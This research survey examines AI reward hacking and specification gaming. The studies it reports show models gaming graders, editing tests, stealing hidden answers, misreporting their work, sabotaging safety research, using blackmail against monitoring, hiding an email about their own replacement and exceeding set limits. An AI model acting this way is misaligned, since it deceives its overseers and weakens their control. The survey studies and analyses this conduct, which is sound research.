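| Email assistant | Hiding an email about replacing the email assistant more often than one about replacing a different assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording invalid sales |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
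| Coding (two settings, with easy and hard problems) | Passing every test, including one that requires a wrong answer |
| Multiple choice, with scores revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that is supposed to score highly |
| Multiple choice, with a rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that carries a high reward |

In the customer service and email settings, a single action can have an innocent explanation, so the researchers measured gaming as the difference between two rates. If a model withholds the link from 40% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate is 30%.

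Every leading model tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least often. Most of these models date from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how newer models behave.

The comparison of models before and after training should stay relevant for longer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The trained model gamed more often in every pair, by 32% for OLMo 3, 56% for DeepSeek and up to 170% for the others. These are relative increases, so a 170% rise would take a rate from 10% to 27%. The OLMo comparison probably understates the effect, because its starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. On average,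 gaming rates rose by 301% in the coding and data-entry settings and by 43% in the other settings.

One possible explanation is that training on coding problems had rewarded cheating, as in the example with the wrong test. But the researchers could not see the training tasks, and they say they cannot separate this effect from that of learning to reason at length. Ability also affects the results, because some of the untrained models made so little progress in complicated settings such as data entry that they never got the chance to cheat.

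They also tried two changes to the prompt. The first added instructions for impossible tasks, such as skipping them. In data entry, this brought the rate below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. It worked less well for coding. Across the three settings with impossible tasks, OpenAI's and xAI's models gamed much less, while the other models gamed about as much as before or slightly more. The second change forbade the exact exploit they were measuring. This almost ended the invalid sales but again had less effect on coding. Designers outside a laboratory seldom know in advance which exploit to forbid.

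Models may also look for a grader that nobody has described to them. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI went beyond their intended environment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

### Permission to cheat

Forbidding an exploit often fails. Several groups have instead tried permitting exploits during training, because they worry less about the cheating than about what else a model learns from it.

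The worry comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. As Jose and Stastny describe it, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users, although nobody had trained them to do either. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model in its training prompt that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

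Jose and Stastny reproduced the result. They told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests, and that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They then measured its behavior in simulated conversations and office scenarios. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system to monitor it. In another, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had cheated with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat, but those that had cheated without permission behaved worse.

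The grader and the tricks were the same with and without permission. Only the instruction differed, yet the models learned different things. A likely reason is that a model that stores the answers is disobeying a prompt that asks for a correct program, so training strengthens whatever in the model is associated with disobedience. When the prompt asks only for passing tests, storing the answers is obedient and no longer counts as task gaming, though it still exploits a reward that the developers know to be faulty.

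As with the coin that never moved, a model trained only on prompts that permit cheating could learn either to cheat whenever it can or to cheat only when the prompt allows it. *Countdown-Code* tested which rule two small models had learned. Its training prompt included a line telling the model that the test would pass perfectly, and the models exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the line, the cheating almost disappeared.

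There is good reason not to rely too heavily on inoculation. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that it can leave the misbehaviour in place but tie it to a cue. Their models gave acceptable answers to ordinary questions but bad ones when the prompt resembled the training prompt, sometimes even when the two prompts had opposite meanings. The researchers trained these models by imitation, not by reinforcement learning. The problem was smaller when the models learned from their own responses or from examples with written reasoning, both of which are closer to how companies use reinforcement learning.

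Golechha and colleagues trained a small open model with six instructions, ranging from a request to cheat to a ban on cheating, and found no clear benefit from permitting it. On two of their tests, the highest rates of misbehaviour came with inoculation prompts. But misbehaviour was rare throughout and the error bars were wide, so the result is hard to interpret as evidence for or against permission, as was acknowledged in a discussion under their post.

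In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov deliberately tried to produce the harmful version. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of coding tasks with loopholes. The models learned to cheat often but showed almost no wider misbehaviour. Partway through training, the researchers added a prompt that condemned cheating in the strongest terms, on the theory that knowingly disobeying it would make the models more broadly misaligned. Cheating fell briefly, then rose again, and results on the misalignment tests barely changed. The models never mentioned the ban in their reasoning, so they may have learned to ignore that part of the prompt.

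Hu and colleagues found that forbidding their models to cheat made them take longer to start cheating and do it less. The models' written reasoning often hid the trick or presented it as legitimate. When asked, one model could still identify the tricks as cheating, but it described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

The instruction belongs in the specification for the same reason as the starting state, but its effect seems to vary with the model and the training tasks. Where the permission appears also seems to matter. Jose and Stastny trained another version of their model on about 56,000 synthetic documents, such as articles, that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of cheating and defend it in debate. But after reinforcement learning without the inoculation prompt, it behaved worse than the models that had never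 read the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36. A designer who had only asked the model for its opinion would have expected the documents to work. The experiment used one base model and a modest number of documents, so a larger effort might succeed.

### Graders that reject correct work

The wrong test in the worked example rewarded bad programs and rejected a good one. Rejections of good programs get less attention than exploits, but they may be very common.

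SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that a solution has to pass one group of tests that checks whether it fixes the reported issue and another that checks whether it has broken anything else. OpenAI created this version partly because the tests in the original benchmark were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. For instance, a test might require an exact error message that the problem description never mentions.

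The new version, SWE-bench Verified, also had flawed tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The auditors had picked the most suspicious problems, so this percentage does not apply to the whole set, but those 82 alone make up about 16% of all 500 problems. Epoch AI, a research institute, had separately estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems were invalid. It also noted that a program can pass every test but introduce a bug that none of them covers.

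SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, so a wrong rejection there makes a model look less capable than it is. In training, a wrong rejection makes honest work pay less. Suppose a model's honest program is correct with probability p, the grader rejects correct programs at a rate b, and it accepts incorrect ones at a rate a. Honest work then earns, on average,

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

With p = 0.8, a = 0.05 and b = 0, honest work earns 0.81, more than a trick that fools the grader 70% of the time. If the grader rejects 30% of correct programs, and the trick's success rate and the model's programming ability stay the same, honest work earns only 0.57 and the trick becomes the better policy.

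A grader that is stricter about cheating can also reject more correct solutions. When Hu and colleagues added a second model to review the code, fewer cheating programs got through, but some of the reviewing models also rejected genuine solutions. The researchers did not fully trust their strict grader, so they counted a program as a confirmed cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the lenient grader and failed the strict one.

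## Is there a test that separates a creative solution from a gaming one?

Graders sometimes reject correct programs, and human experts have mistaken good solutions for errors. A reliable test would help with both problems, but according to Krakovna and colleagues, there is no objective way to tell a welcome surprise from an unwelcome one. People use several tests anyway, and each works in some cases.

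### Two results that looked like errors

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Go players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that players were so shocked they thought the operator might have made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, the people watching spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan. AlphaGo won the game, and players now regard the move as reasonable.

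Mario Krenn had a similar experience with a program that designed experiments in quantum optics. It combined virtual versions of the parts in his laboratory, such as lasers and beam splitters, and calculated the state of the resulting light. Krenn was looking for complex forms of *entanglement*, in which the properties of several photons are linked. In his simplified account, two photons with 3-dimensional entanglement are both red, both green or both blue. He gave the program enough resources for two such pairs, so he expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. When he came back a week later, the program had found a state with 10 dimensions.

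Krenn had assumed that each of the two crystals would produce one pair of photons. In the program's design, either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second one did, and quantum mechanics left both possibilities open, so the photons' source became another property that could contribute to their entanglement. After discussing it with his supervisor for a few days, Krenn realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from a famous experiment of the early 1990s, which he had not known about. He and his colleagues extended the technique to many other cases by hand. They also found a link to graph theory, and several groups have since observed some of the resulting predictions in the laboratory.

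A bug in the simulator could also have produced a result above the supposed limit, and Krenn could not have ruled that out from the number 10 alone.

### A high score on the true reward

The most obvious test is whether a solution scores well on the true reward, because a gaming solution scores well only on the proxy.

This works when somebody can write down the true reward. Google DeepMind's FunSearch uses a language model to write programs and an automatic evaluator to score what they produce. One of its tasks was to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three points on a line. Anyone can check a proposed set by counting the points and testing every group of three. The sets FunSearch found gave the biggest improvement in 20 years to the best known lower bound for the problem.

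FunSearch also produced exploits. For example, one program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. Rechecking each result on a separate computer, with a clean copy of the answer, would expose that trick and confirm the large sets.

Usually, though, designers use a proxy because they do not have the true reward. The formal definition of hackability from Skalse and colleagues has the same limitation, since it requires a true return to compare with the proxy return.

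The physicists agreed that the tokamak controller had found a new control strategy by using coils meant for another purpose. They were surprised that it worked at all, but they rejected it because of the strain on the machine. A reward that captured everything they wanted would have accounted for this strain, but nobody had included it in the reward before the controller caused it.

### Keeping to the rules

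A second possible test counts a solution as creative if it breaks no rule of the domain, even if it breaks conventions. Move 37 passes because the rules of Go allow a stone on the fifth line, though players are usually taught to avoid it. Krenn's result also passes, because the program used only the parts he had supplied and the limit of nine was his own deduction, not a rule.

The test also catches some gaming. The AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own research code, had a two-hour limit on each experiment, set by its designers. When one experiment ran out of time, the system broke this rule by editing its code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster.

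But the flipped brick also passes, since turning a brick over breaks no rule of physics or of the simulator. Whether box surfing in hide-and-seek passes depends on which rules count, because the simulator allowed it but real physics would not.

An agent cannot break a rule that its environment fully enforces. The AI Scientist, for example, could change its time limit only because nothing stopped it. If "the rules" means whatever the environment enforces, every solution follows them and passes the test. A solution can fail only if the designers also have rules that the environment doesn't enforce, and those rules are part of what the designers want.

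Even a clearly stated rule may not separate a creative solution from a gaming one. Meta's agent Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Its designers made its messages match its plans, so it generally did not lie about what it would do. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, says that when an honest message would have hurt its position, Cicero often sent nothing, and in the next round it quite often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time. Neither behaviour broke the rule, because silence does not misstate a plan and the apology was a lie about the past. Diplomacy allows lying, so a player might admire this, while somebody who wanted an honest negotiator would call it a loophole.

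### Working somewhere else

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave coding agents a policy that includes a more practical test. Under the policy, reward hacking means getting a passing score without a correct, general solution, and an approach is reward hacking if it "would not work on unseen inputs or in a different evaluation environment".

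This test correctly catches a program that returns stored answers for the lists it is tested on, because the program fails on any other list. The test also catches the evolved radio, which needed nearby computers to work. Krenn's technique passes because it worked in many other set-ups.

The test is too strict in some cases, because failure in a new situation can come from a mistake or from too little variety in training as easily as from an exploit. A program with an ordinary bug may fail on an empty list, but that isn't cheating. The CoinRun agent that ran to the end of every level failed when the coin was placed elsewhere, although it had done what its designers wanted throughout training.

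The opposite error occurs when an exploit is general. An arm that has learned to flip bricks can flip bricks of any colour from many starting positions and earn the faulty reward every time. The policy does not make such exploits acceptable, because it only classifies approaches that fail elsewhere as hacking. Whether an approach that works elsewhere is acceptable depends on the word "correct", which needs its own standard.

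In Gomez's experiment, the choice of standard changed the results considerably. Eight models worked on nine programming problems, most of which had checkers that rejected valid answers. For instance, a problem might allow several answers while its checker accepted only one. Across four versions of the experiment, models edited the test files in 95 runs. In 70 of those, the submitted solution was correct and would have worked on unseen inputs, so some of the edits may have been closer to repairs than to cheating.

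Gomez counted all 95 as reward hacking because the rule was to judge the act, not the outcome. By that rule, the models hacked in 85 of 360 runs (23.6%) when they had neither the policy nor a channel for reporting faults. In 30 of those 85 runs, a model edited the tests but submitted a correct solution. Excluding these lowers the rate to 55 of 360, or about 15%. Gomez prefers to judge the act because a researcher can fix that rule in advance, whereas judging the outcome depends on who decides what is correct. The rule makes the count easier to repeat, but it does not show that every edit was against the user's wishes.

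Testing in another environment also assumes that the agent behaves there as it would elsewhere. *AI Finds A Way* recounts a 2001 experiment in which researchers wanted to block any mutation that made evolving computer programs copy themselves faster. They tested each mutant in isolation and discarded the fast ones, but copying rates eventually rose. The programs had evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and stop copying themselves there.

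### The designer's approval

Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is often easier to judge whether an outcome is right than to specify it in advance. A designer could therefore look at what the agent did and decide whether to accept it. This works well for the boat that circled in the lagoon, because anyone who wanted a race would reject that behaviour. It also worked for the tokamak, where the physicists recognised a danger that was missing from the reward.

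It failed for the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera, because the people judging it approved a grasp that never happened.

People can also reject behaviour they would want if they understood it. A Go expert who had to accept or reject Move 37 immediately might well have rejected it. Something similar happened in poker with Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017. With 100 dollars in the pot, people usually bet between 25 and 100 dollars, but Libratus would sometimes bet around 10,000. Noam Brown, who led the project, says many top players had ignored such bets because they associated them with bad players, who bet everything for no good reason. Large bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

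More information makes approval more reliable. A second camera would have exposed the false grasp, and the rest of the game showed that Move 37 was a good move. FunSearch gave its users programs they could read, where another method might have given only a list of points. The researchers noticed that one program treated certain points as interchangeable, so they restricted the search to sets with that symmetry and quickly found much larger ones. They could accept these results partly because they understood how the programs built them.

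A designer who knew everything relevant and had unlimited time to think could, in effect, supply the true reward. Real designers have to stop thinking sooner, and they are most likely to misjudge complicated solutions.

### The agent's own account

With a language model, a designer can also ask whether its behaviour went against the user's wishes. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the task set-up to get impossibly high scores. The models showed that they knew the user did not intend this, and they disavowed cheating when asked. METR had tried the tasks on people and models to make sure the instructions were clear, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation.

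In those cases the model's answer agrees with the evaluator's verdict. An admission is useful evidence, since the model could compare its instructions with what it did. But a model that admits nothing may still have gamed the task. One of the models that Hu and colleagues trained to tamper with tests described its tampering as a way to prevent cheating.

Models also leave a lot out of their answers when nobody asks. In Gomez's experiment, models mentioned the edit in their submitted answers in only 3 of the 95 runs with edited test files. Across all 1,800 runs on the faulty problems, a monitor found concerns about the tests in the models' reasoning or code comments 797 times, but the submitted answers contained such concerns only 213 times.

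An agent can also sincerely report that it followed the user's wishes when it didn't, because it wrongly believes it has done the job. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had agents repair faults in running software and report whether they had succeeded. In one variant, an outside process put the fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that the fault was gone. Each time, it had run a test that happened to pass just before the fault returned.

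A model also cannot report that it has violated a designer's wish if it has no information about that wish. Even if the tokamak controller had been able to answer questions, it could not have reported that the physicists would object to the strain, because nothing in its training involved strain. AlphaGo and the arm with the bricks cannot answer questions at all.

### Agreement among judges

Several judgments can be compared when no single one is reliable. Fu and colleagues used four language models as judges. Each read the record of an agent's run and gave it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.3 marked the run as suspicious, for behaviour such as looking for solution files, which usually did not affect the result. A score of at least 0.85 marked it as an exploit, typically because the agent had tried to pass the checks without making the intended repair. If the agent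 also passed the checks, the run counted as a successful exploit.

The judges disagreed widely about the 2,272 runs that all four had scored.

| Judge | Honest | Suspicious | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.6% | 27.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.7% | 65.1% | 3.2% |

Two judges will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often use a measure called *Cohen's kappa*:

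κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra put a run in the same category 44.4% of the time. With the proportions in the table, chance alone would give

0.850 × 0.317 + 0.150 × 0.651 + 0 × 0.032 = 0.367

so κ = (0.444 − 0.367)/(1 − 0.367) ≈ 0.12. The best pair, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 0.67.

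Much of the disagreement seems to be about how bad a run must be before it counts as suspicious. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra chose the same category only 51% of the time, but they largely agreed on which runs were worse than others, with a correlation of 0.85 between their rankings. Fu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, the strictest of the four judges, for their main results on reward hacking. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, they would have reported far less suspicious behaviour from the same agents.

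They give no figure for how often the judges agree with people. They tried to add human labels, but say that this needs further investigation. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that using language models to evaluate other models can add uncertainty when nobody checks the results against human judgement or the task itself. The four-way comparison also leaves out about a quarter of the 3,000 runs, mostly because a model refused to judge them, and those runs may have differed from the rest.

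Judges who agree more often can still share a mistake. Many Go experts would probably have agreed at first that Move 37 was an error. Language models can share errors too. Rainbow Teaming, a system described in *AI Finds A Way*, searched for prompts that would make a model give unsafe answers, and used a second model to check whether each one had worked. Some of the prompts were so unlike ordinary text that they confused both models. The second model then labelled safe answers as unsafe, and the collection filled up with prompts that did not work.

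A judge may also rely too much on the agent's description of its own work. In a project called ACES, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills they required. The first model began to add comments listing advanced skills that its simple puzzles didn't need, and the second copied those skills into its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

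### One set of runs, three results

Evaluators have to decide what counts as cheating, because their results depend on it. METR (2026) faced this question when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

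METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent set-up. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

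If METR counts these runs as failures, which is its usual rule, the model's time horizon is about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). If METR leaves them out, the estimate rises to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), partly because no data remain for several of the long tasks. If METR counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

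Yet the two examples are easy to classify. Stealing a hidden answer in a programming test is cheating by almost any standard. But a run with a stolen answer does not show whether the model could have solved the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. METR also has to detect the cheating. A perfect definition of gaming would therefore have removed only part of the uncertainty.

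In Gomez's experiment, by contrast, it was clear when a model had edited a test file, but the rate of hacking depended on whether the definition counted that edit as hacking even when the model's solution was correct.

### Do the tests fail in principle or only at the margin?

Suppose two researchers run Krenn's program with the same parts and scoring. One wants the most complex entanglement the laboratory can produce. The other wants to know what two separate sources of photon pairs can do, but forgot to require that the sources stay separate. Both get the 10-dimensional state, which is a discovery for the first researcher and a loophole for the second.

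A test that uses only the specification S and the behaviour B gives the same verdict V(S, B) for both researchers, because S and B are the same for both. That verdict must be wrong for one of them, however the test is refined. On this reading, Krakovna and colleagues are right, and such a test fails in principle. Their own spectrum also depends on intent, since it orders solutions by how correct the specification was, and a specification can only be correct relative to what somebody wanted.

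Their claim is less convincing if it means that no objective verdict is possible even when the intent is known. Somebody chooses a speed limit, but once it is posted, a measurement can settle whether a driver is speeding. Language models make comparing behavior with intent easier than it was in 2020, because the prompt usually states what the user wants.

Gomez's experiment suggests that such verdicts can be consistent. Because the checkers were faulty, Gomez needed another way to decide which solutions were correct. Two models from different companies, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2, each wrote a rule for judging every problem. They saw only the problem statement, not the faulty checker or any solution. Gomez found no genuine disagreement between their rules over 424 disputed runs. Nine problems are a small sample, and two models can make the same mistake. Still, the four judges of Fu and colleagues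 disagreed much more, probably because a competitive programming problem specifies exactly what a correct answer is, whereas each judge has to choose a threshold for "suspicious".

Judging a solution against a precise statement of the designer's intent therefore seems objective enough for practical use, with disputes only over borderline cases. Writing that statement takes some care, because people easily confuse what they want with what they expect.

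| Case | What people expected | What they wanted | Did they get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Shoulder hits on the third or fourth line | To win the game | Yes |
| Krenn's search | At most 9 dimensions | Complex entanglement from the available parts | Yes |
| Flipped brick | A brick above 3 cm is in the gripper | One brick stacked on the other | No |
| Tokamak coils | Each coil serves its usual purpose | Stable plasma without risk to the reactor | Only the stable plasma |
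| Box surfing | Agents push off from the ground | Tool use, perhaps with realistic movement | Unclear |

Every case in the table was surprising because an expectation turned out to be false. The surprise was welcome only when people still got what they wanted. If Krenn had treated his expected limit of nine dimensions as a requirement and set the program to discard any state above it as an error, he would have missed the discovery.

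Even with this approach, it remains unclear whether box surfing is a creative solution or a gaming one. The researchers hoped to see untaught tool use of this kind, and they left box surfing in the game. That does not show whether they also wanted realistic movement, and studying the agents further would not show it either.

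## Whose intent counts, and when is it settled?

The hide-and-seek researchers may never have decided whether their agents had to move realistically. If so, they had no intent on this point that we could discover by asking them now. We judge whether a solution is gaming by comparing it with somebody's intent, so the judgment can only be as definite as the intent. I(p, t, x) denotes whether person p, at time t, wants outcome x. Its value can be yes, no or undecided, and it can change over time and differ between people looking at the same run.

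### Cases nobody imagined

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. An ideal contract, which economists call a *complete contingent contract*, would specify the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. People can rarely write one, because they can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time and money, and courts can't check some of the relevant facts.

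Even a contract that looks complete can leave things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a farmer who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. They argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons, so designers should expect misspecification to be routine.

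The peas are an easy case because both parties would have accepted these exceptions if somebody had mentioned them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a harder one, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart said that general terms have an *open texture*, with clear cases and a fringe where ordinary use does not settle whether the term applies.

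Hart thought lawmakers could not avoid this, because they cannot foresee every case and their aims are therefore partly unsettled too. Those who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park and were thinking of cars. They had never weighed quiet against a child's enjoyment of a toy car. When a child arrives with one, somebody has to choose, and he thought the choice makes the original aim more definite rather than uncovering an answer that already existed.

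The flipped Lego brick is like the rotten peas. The researchers had no rule against flipping, but they would have rejected it at once if asked. Box surfing may be more like the toy car. In both cases the written specification doesn't mention the behavior, so reading it more closely would not show which kind of gap it has.

### Deciding after seeing the solution

People sometimes leave gaps in contracts on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe *planned renegotiation*, in which the parties leave some terms until later because they expect to learn more. The parties may also leave a gap for a court to fill, since the court will know more than they do now. Designers who adjust a reward by trial and error work in a similar way, because they often find out what they object to by watching an agent do it.

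Seeing a solution can remind designers of something they wanted all along. The tokamak physicists, for instance, already cared about the reactor before they saw the strain on it. Seeing one can also make designers decide something they had left open, or change their minds. Bird and Layzell's circuit that picked up radio waves was a failed oscillator, but it interested them enough that they wrote a paper about it. The circuit failed by their original aim but succeeded by one they acquired later, and these verdicts do not conflict because they apply to different times.

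The timing of the designer's intent matters because "gaming" is usually a complaint. If a farmer delivers good peas and the buyer decides the next day that she would rather have beans, the farmer has not cheated her. So it seems fairest to call a solution gaming only if it goes against what the designer wanted when setting the task. The designer can still decide later, based on a changed view, whether to keep the solution and what to train next.

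If later approval were all that counted, an agent could also succeed by changing what people want. The imagined traffic system, for example, nudges drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach, and by the time anyone asked them, the drivers might sincerely want to go there. Comparing their answers with what they wanted earlier would show the change, but not whether the system had manipulated them or given them a good reason to go somewhere else.

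### Different people, one run

Someone testing an algorithm may welcome a loophole that someone who wants stacked bricks would reject. Similar conflicts occur with ordinary software. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a program that passes a test, but the test is wrong. The assistant corrects the test, writes a program that works and reports both changes.

| Person | What they want from the run | Did they get it? |
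|---|---|---|
| User | A working program | Yes |
| Evaluator | A score on a fixed set of tests | No |
| Developer | An assistant that edits tests only with permission | Depends on what the user allowed |

Under Gomez's rule, this run would count as hacking because the assistant edited a test. The rule is reasonable for an evaluator, but a user who only needed the program might be satisfied.

Sometimes the same behavior satisfies one person and fails another. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) describes tests in which researchers gave a model a goal and then an ambiguous instruction from a user who wanted something else. In one scenario, the model's goal is to keep as many gold rings as possible, and the user asks for some of them. A model that exploits the loophole hands over one ring, which serves whoever set the goal but not the user, who probably meant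 more than one.

Under Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' definition, a high-scoring action counts as gaming if either developers or users object to it. This rule is practical for comparing models, but it can label behaviour as gaming even when one party wanted it. For example, a company that cared only about its ratings might be pleased with a customer service model that hid the rating link from hostile customers.

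People outside the arrangement can also suffer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair, which leads them to mislead customers about what needs repairing. The mechanics are cheating the customers either way, but whether they are also gaming the pay scheme depends on the owner's intent. An honest owner would say they were, while a dishonest owner might have hoped for exactly this, in which case they are not.

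The individual verdicts are still factual. In the coding example, the user got a working program and the evaluator lost a valid score. The question "Was it gaming?" is incomplete until someone specifies whose task it was.

### Could an intent be nothing at all?

So far, we have assumed that a person has a definite intent about at least some cases. In a 1982 book, the philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work that seems to rule out even this.

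Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that this answer agrees with what she has always meant by "plus". Perhaps she meant *quus*, which works like this:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

If she meant quus, she should now answer 5. Her past answers do not settle which rule she meant, because they fit both. She might say that she learned to add by counting two heaps together, but she has also used "count" only finitely many times, so the sceptic can reinterpret it in the same way.

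She might also appeal to how she is disposed to answer. Kripke objects that nobody has dispositions for numbers too long to take in. Dispositions also include a tendency to make mistakes, so they show what she would say, not what she ought to say. A mental image doesn't settle the matter either, since she could apply it in more than one way. The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which rule she meant.

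The same argument applies to a designer who wants stacked bricks. Suppose a robot can produce 30 arrangements of bricks, and the designer has judged whether 20 of them are acceptable. Each of the other ten could be acceptable or unacceptable, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules fit the designer's judgements. The designer could add the instruction "put one brick on top of the other", but this helps only if "on top of" already has a fixed meaning, which the sceptic denies.

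This goes further than the problem in CoinRun, where the designers at least knew that they wanted the agent to get the coin. According to the sceptic, there is no fact for the designers to know. It would then be impossible to distinguish creative solutions from gaming ones, because there would be no intent for a solution to satisfy or violate.

The argument applies to all language, so it gives no special reason to doubt that an agent has gamed its task. If no fact fixes what the designer meant by "stacked", then no fact fixes what anyone means by "plus" or by a legal move in Go. People still correct each other's sums, and the argument gives no reason to trust them less when they judge whether a brick is stacked. Kripke's own solution was that we can properly describe someone as meaning addition if her answers agree with her community's. Few commentators think Wittgenstein would have accepted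 this solution, but by its standard people can also properly say that flipping a brick is not stacking it.

Open texture is a more realistic problem than quus, because people do hesitate over whether a rule against vehicles in the park covers toy cars. But other cases remain clear. A driver who takes a short cut through the park breaks the rule, even though it is vague about roller skates.

### Do people agree about loopholes?

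If agreement in a community is the standard, experiments can test how well people agree. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, first surveyed 260 parents, after excluding seven other people who failed a comprehension check. The parents read a definition of loophole behaviour with examples, then classified what children did in two stories. The loophole was correctly identified by 93% of them, and the plain refusal by 91%.

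They then wrote nine stories, based on the parents' own examples, in which a parent asks a child to do something. Each story had three possible endings. In one, a mother tells her daughter she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. The daughter puts her toys away, carries on playing, or piles everything on her bed. Fifty-five adults each read nine endings, three of each kind, and rated from 0 to 3 how much trouble the child would be in, how upset the parent would be, and how amused the parent would be.

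On average, the adults expected a loophole to cause 0.65 points less trouble than a refusal and to upset the parent 0.68 points less. They also expected the parent to find it funnier than either refusal or obedience. In a pilot study with 20 children, the difference in expected trouble was 0.61 points for those aged about four to six and 1.16 for those aged about six to ten.

Later studies with more children found a similar pattern. According to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’*, 108 children aged four to nine judged how much trouble a child in a story would get into. The four-year-olds expected the same trouble for using a loophole as for ignoring the request, while those aged five to eight expected less for the loophole. In another task, described by the child-development site BOLD, 50 children aged five to nine had to help a child in a story be "a little tricky or sneaky"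 about a parent's request, and the older ones came up with more loopholes. *Learning Loopholes*, which covers four studies with 733 participants, reports that children expect others to use loopholes more often when their goals conflict with those of the person asking.

A later paper from the same line of research, *Loopholes*, concludes that people "reliably distinguish" loopholes from compliance and refusal. This is good evidence that people share the concept of a loophole, but weaker evidence about difficult cases, because its stories involve familiar requests whose meaning is obvious to most readers.

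The ratings also measure more than whether people recognize a loophole. Bridgers and colleagues point out that a child who is told to stop hitting his sister and starts kicking her instead might get into more trouble than if he had kept hitting her. *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that people judge intentional misunderstandings to be worse when they involve moral violations. Two judges can therefore agree that a solution is a loophole but disagree about how bad it is.

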